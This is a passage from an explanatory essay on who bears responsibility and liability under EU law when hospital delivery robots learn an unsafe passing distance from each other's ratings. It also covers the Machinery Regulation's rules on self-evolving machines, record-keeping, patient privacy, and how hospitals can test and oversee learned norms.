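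Responsibility can also mean deserving blame, owing an explanation, having a duty to prevent harm, or having to pay for it. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Lack of control is a good reason not to blame someone, but a much weaker reason not to make them pay. For example, an employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake that the employer could not have predicted.

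Some of the gap remains, because if everyone had tested carefully and all the evidence had suggested that 60 centimetres was safe, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. The hospital could still name someone in advance who has to explain the standard and can suspend it. That person would need the time and authority to refuse a change, since someone who had to approve 50 changes every morning would mainly serve to take the blame.

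### What the injured patient could claim

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not at fault, and it counts software as a product. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) describes it as the main EU no-fault regime for harm from AI, following the withdrawal of a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025.

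A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale, and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. The other robots' approval of a close pass therefore does not determine whether a robot is defective.

**The medicine robot's maker** would be the most obvious party for the patient to sue. Makers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within their control, including updates they allow someone else to supply. A maker that agreed to let the evaluator change passing distances would probably lose the defence. Following the fleet's standard would not excuse the maker either, because the directive excuses only defects that result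 from complying with legal requirements.

The maker could still try to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That is much harder than proving that it didn't expect the robot to learn a norm of 60 centimetres. Countries may also restrict or remove this defence. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer’s liability for continuous product learning*, quotes the directive's preamble, under which a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

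The makers of the other robots are harder to hold liable. Their robots supplied ratings, and Izquierdo Grau points out that the directive's preamble does not treat information as a product. The patient would have to show that the rating software was a defective component of the medicine robot, or sue for negligence under national law, which the directive still allows.

**The evaluator's operator** is more exposed to liability. An online service counts as a component of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without the service. If the medicine robot needs the evaluator to set its passing distance, the operator could be liable alongside the maker.

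**The hospital** is usually only a user, so a claim against it would depend on national law. But the directive also defines anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. This might include a hospital that wrote its own evaluator, although a public hospital could argue that it was not acting commercially.

If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies can settle their shares afterwards. A contract between the hospital and the maker can't reduce what the patient is owed. The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence that the directive requires it to disclose. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows they are likely but technical complexity makes them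 excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a patient who stays in bed because the corridor is frightening would probably receive no compensation.

### When the new liability rules apply

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. Robots already on the wards by that December stay under the 1985 directive. Lawyers disagreed about whether that directive treated software as a product.

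Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from the second half of 2026, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve others had prepared drafts.

Liability normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market. Izquierdo Grau considers this a poor fit for products that keep changing. The ten years start again after a "substantial modification", but a learned change in passing distance might not count as one. The directive uses the definition in product safety law where one exists, and the definition for machinery is narrow. The maker must not have foreseen the change, and the change must create or increase a risk that requires new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. Cutting the passing distance by 20 centimetres could be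 dangerous without requiring any of these.

### Machines that change their own rules

A delivery robot also has to meet safety rules before anyone can sell it. From 20 January 2027, these will be in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. Several of its requirements concern what it calls self-evolving behaviour:

- The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution, as far as they are foreseeable at the time of sale.
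- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must not be able to change its settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.

The third requirement would apply directly to the patient's fall. If 60 centimetres was hazardous, the maker should have made it impossible for the robot to learn that distance. That failure would also help the patient in court, because courts presume a product is defective if it breaches a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.

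The regulation also requires makers to account for psychological stress in people who share a space with machines. This gives some protection to the frightened patient, who would probably get no compensation under the liability directive.

Machine-learning systems that evolve and ensure a safety function face a stricter approval procedure. A maker might avoid it by keeping collision avoidance fixed and presenting the learned distance as a courtesy. That design would be sensible if the fixed part kept patients safe, but it would not have protected this patient, who fell without being touched.

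In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, directly applies its detailed high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. A robot sold in 2027 may therefore be subject to the Machinery Regulation's general rules on self-evolving behaviour but not to the additional requirements.

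### What a safety assessment can still cover

An assessment before sale can cover the limits within which the fleet may learn, but it can't show that a distance the fleet learns next year will suit the patients on a particular ward. For example, an assessor could approve any passing distance from 80 to 150 centimetres and any speed up to 1 metre per second, then test whether the robot rejects an instruction to pass at 79 centimetres.

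Similarly, under Recital 128 of the AI Act, changes that a system learns after sale don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. For machinery, the recital is now a guide to how the Commission may write its requirements and doesn't apply directly.

The assessor has to test settings in combination, because a short distance and a high speed may each be safe on their own but not together. Two settings have four combinations of extreme values, and ten have 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Testing all of these is enough only if the worst case is always at an extreme, and it may not be. For example, a robot that alternates between fast and slow may startle people more than one that is always fast.

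A change of use can also make an assessment out of date. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that new legal duties may apply when someone uses a system in a riskier area. If the hospital began using linen robots to guide patients to X-ray, the old limits might no longer be safe, even if the robots had learned nothing new.

### Records that show how the norm arose

After the fall, an investigator would need to find out how 80 centimetres became 60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that complex systems make it harder to assign responsibility after something goes wrong. The investigator would need at least four kinds of record:

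| Record | What it should contain |
| --- | --- |
| Ratings | The rater and its software version, the time, the measured distance and speed, what the rater couldn't see, its verdict and its reason |
| Trust weights | How much each rater counted at the time, and why its weight last changed |
| Decisions | The ratings the evaluator used or rejected, the standard it compared them with, and who approved the result |
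| Versions | The standard each robot was using, with the dates and times it was in force |

With these records, the investigator could rerun the calculation. Suppose the final standard was a weighted average. The linen robot's ratings favoured 50 centimetres, with a weight of 0.4, the meal robot's favoured 60, also with 0.4, and the laboratory robot's favoured 80, with 0.2:

0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 60

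Without the linen robot, the average would have been (24 + 16) ÷ 0.6, or about 67 centimetres, so the linen robot lowered the standard by about 7 centimetres. This would show the investigator where to look next, though it wouldn't prove that the robot's maker was at fault. If the evaluator had stored only the current weights, the investigator couldn't do this calculation for an earlier date.

The law does not guarantee all of these records. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years, and data on the safety decisions of self-evolving machines for one year. Both are only for showing national authorities that the machine complies. An injured patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so the decision data could be gone before the case begins.

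The liability directive requires defendants to disclose relevant evidence they hold. If the patient sues only the robot's maker and the evaluator's operator has the ratings, the maker may have nothing to disclose. The hospital's contract should therefore require that it receive its own copy of the records, which would also protect it if the operator went bankrupt.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. At 1 kilobyte per rating, 1,000 ratings a day would take up about 3.65 gigabytes in ten years. Video would need far more space and be much more intrusive.

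### The people the robots film

A robot that watches another robot also films nearby patients, visitors and nurses. None of these people is being evaluated, and a patient who needs the bathroom can't easily avoid the corridor. The liability directive leaves EU data protection law fully in force, so wanting good evidence does not by itself justify keeping every recording.

If the robots normally send the evaluator only measurements, they need to store a short clip only when someone falls, a patient stops suddenly or somebody reports the pass. The hospital could keep the measurements and the evaluator's decisions for ten years, but delete clips after a few days unless there was an injury or a complaint. Measurements can still identify a patient who is the only one on the ward using a walking frame, so access to them should be limited too.

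The hospital may need sensitive information to find out whether its robots treat some patients worse. A picture of someone with a walking frame, for example, reveals something about that person's health. The European Union's July 2026 amendment lets firms use sensitive data to detect bias in AI systems, but only if other data would not be enough. Firms must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. They also can't share it with other parties, so sharing clips across a network of robots from several makers would conflict with the amendment. High-risk AI in machinery is now outside most of the AI Act, so it isn't clear that the permission covers these robots.

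Letting patients refuse storage would respect their wishes, but it could distort the evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are afraid of the robots. If half of those 20 refuse, along with 8 of the other 80, the records cover 82 patients, of whom 10 are afraid, so the share appears to be 12% instead of 20%. The hospital should therefore ask people who refuse whether they would answer a question about the robots without being filmed.

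### Who should run the evaluator

A robot maker should not judge its own robots, so someone else has to run the evaluator. The hospital knows the ward and has duties to its patients, but it also wants deliveries on time, and its records could be used against it in court. An outside company would be more independent, though it might hesitate to annoy the hospital that pays it. A public body would have less reason to favour anyone but would know little about a particular ward.

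An outside company could reasonably operate the software, with the hospital responsible for the standard on its wards. A small panel including nurses, patients and a safety engineer could suspend a standard without either's agreement. The operator should also have to tell the robots' makers about every change, because the makers have legal duties and may not otherwise know what their robots are doing.

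### Asking the people who don't rate

Patients on the panel can't speak for everyone, so the hospital also needs a way to test the norm with a larger group. It could use the norm-learning game proposed by Malle and colleagues, in which human teachers correct the robot's plans. The robot would also compare the teachers' answers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification, which would show the teachers where they disagree.

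Malle and colleagues also ran a study that could be adapted to check a learned norm. They showed 100 people pictures of four settings. For each setting, people judged 14 actions, half from that setting's norms and half from other settings. More than nine in ten recognised the setting's own prescriptions, but they also accepted about half of the prescriptions from other settings. They were worse at telling the setting's own prohibitions from those of other settings.

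A hospital could use the same method with short films of robots passing people at 100, 80, 60 and 20 centimetres, without revealing which distance the fleet uses. If people who accept 60 also accept 20, their approval of 60 means little. The group should include people who use walking frames and repeat the test whenever the standard has moved by more than a few centimetres in total.

Malle and colleagues give no costs, but answering takes very little time. In their study, average times for a "yes" were between about 1.1 and 1.5 seconds, so 56 answers would take less than a minute and a half. Finding people and preparing the scenes would take much longer. As a rough guess, individual half-hour sessions with 30 people would take 15 hours of their time and 15 hours of staff time. With another 50 hours for preparation and analysis, and every hour valued at €50, one round would cost €4,000, or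 €16,000 a year for four rounds. Virtual reality would add to the cost.

A smaller group costs less but is more likely to leave out patients who find a given distance frightening. If one patient in ten finds it frightening, a group of 15 patients has a 79% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 30 has a 96% chance.

People also need a way to object between tests. A patient should be able to tell any nurse, press a button by the bed or ask a relative to write in. The patient shouldn't have to show that a robot broke the current standard, because the standard may be the problem, and no trust weight should reduce how much the objection counts. The robots could give that patient more room the same day, and a named person could decide within a week whether to change the standard for others.

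Some objections will conflict. A patient may want robots to leave more room when they pass, while a nurse complains that robots doing so block the beds. The person who decides should give both a reason and record it with the evaluator's decisions, so that anyone investigating a later accident can see that the hospital was warned and how it responded.
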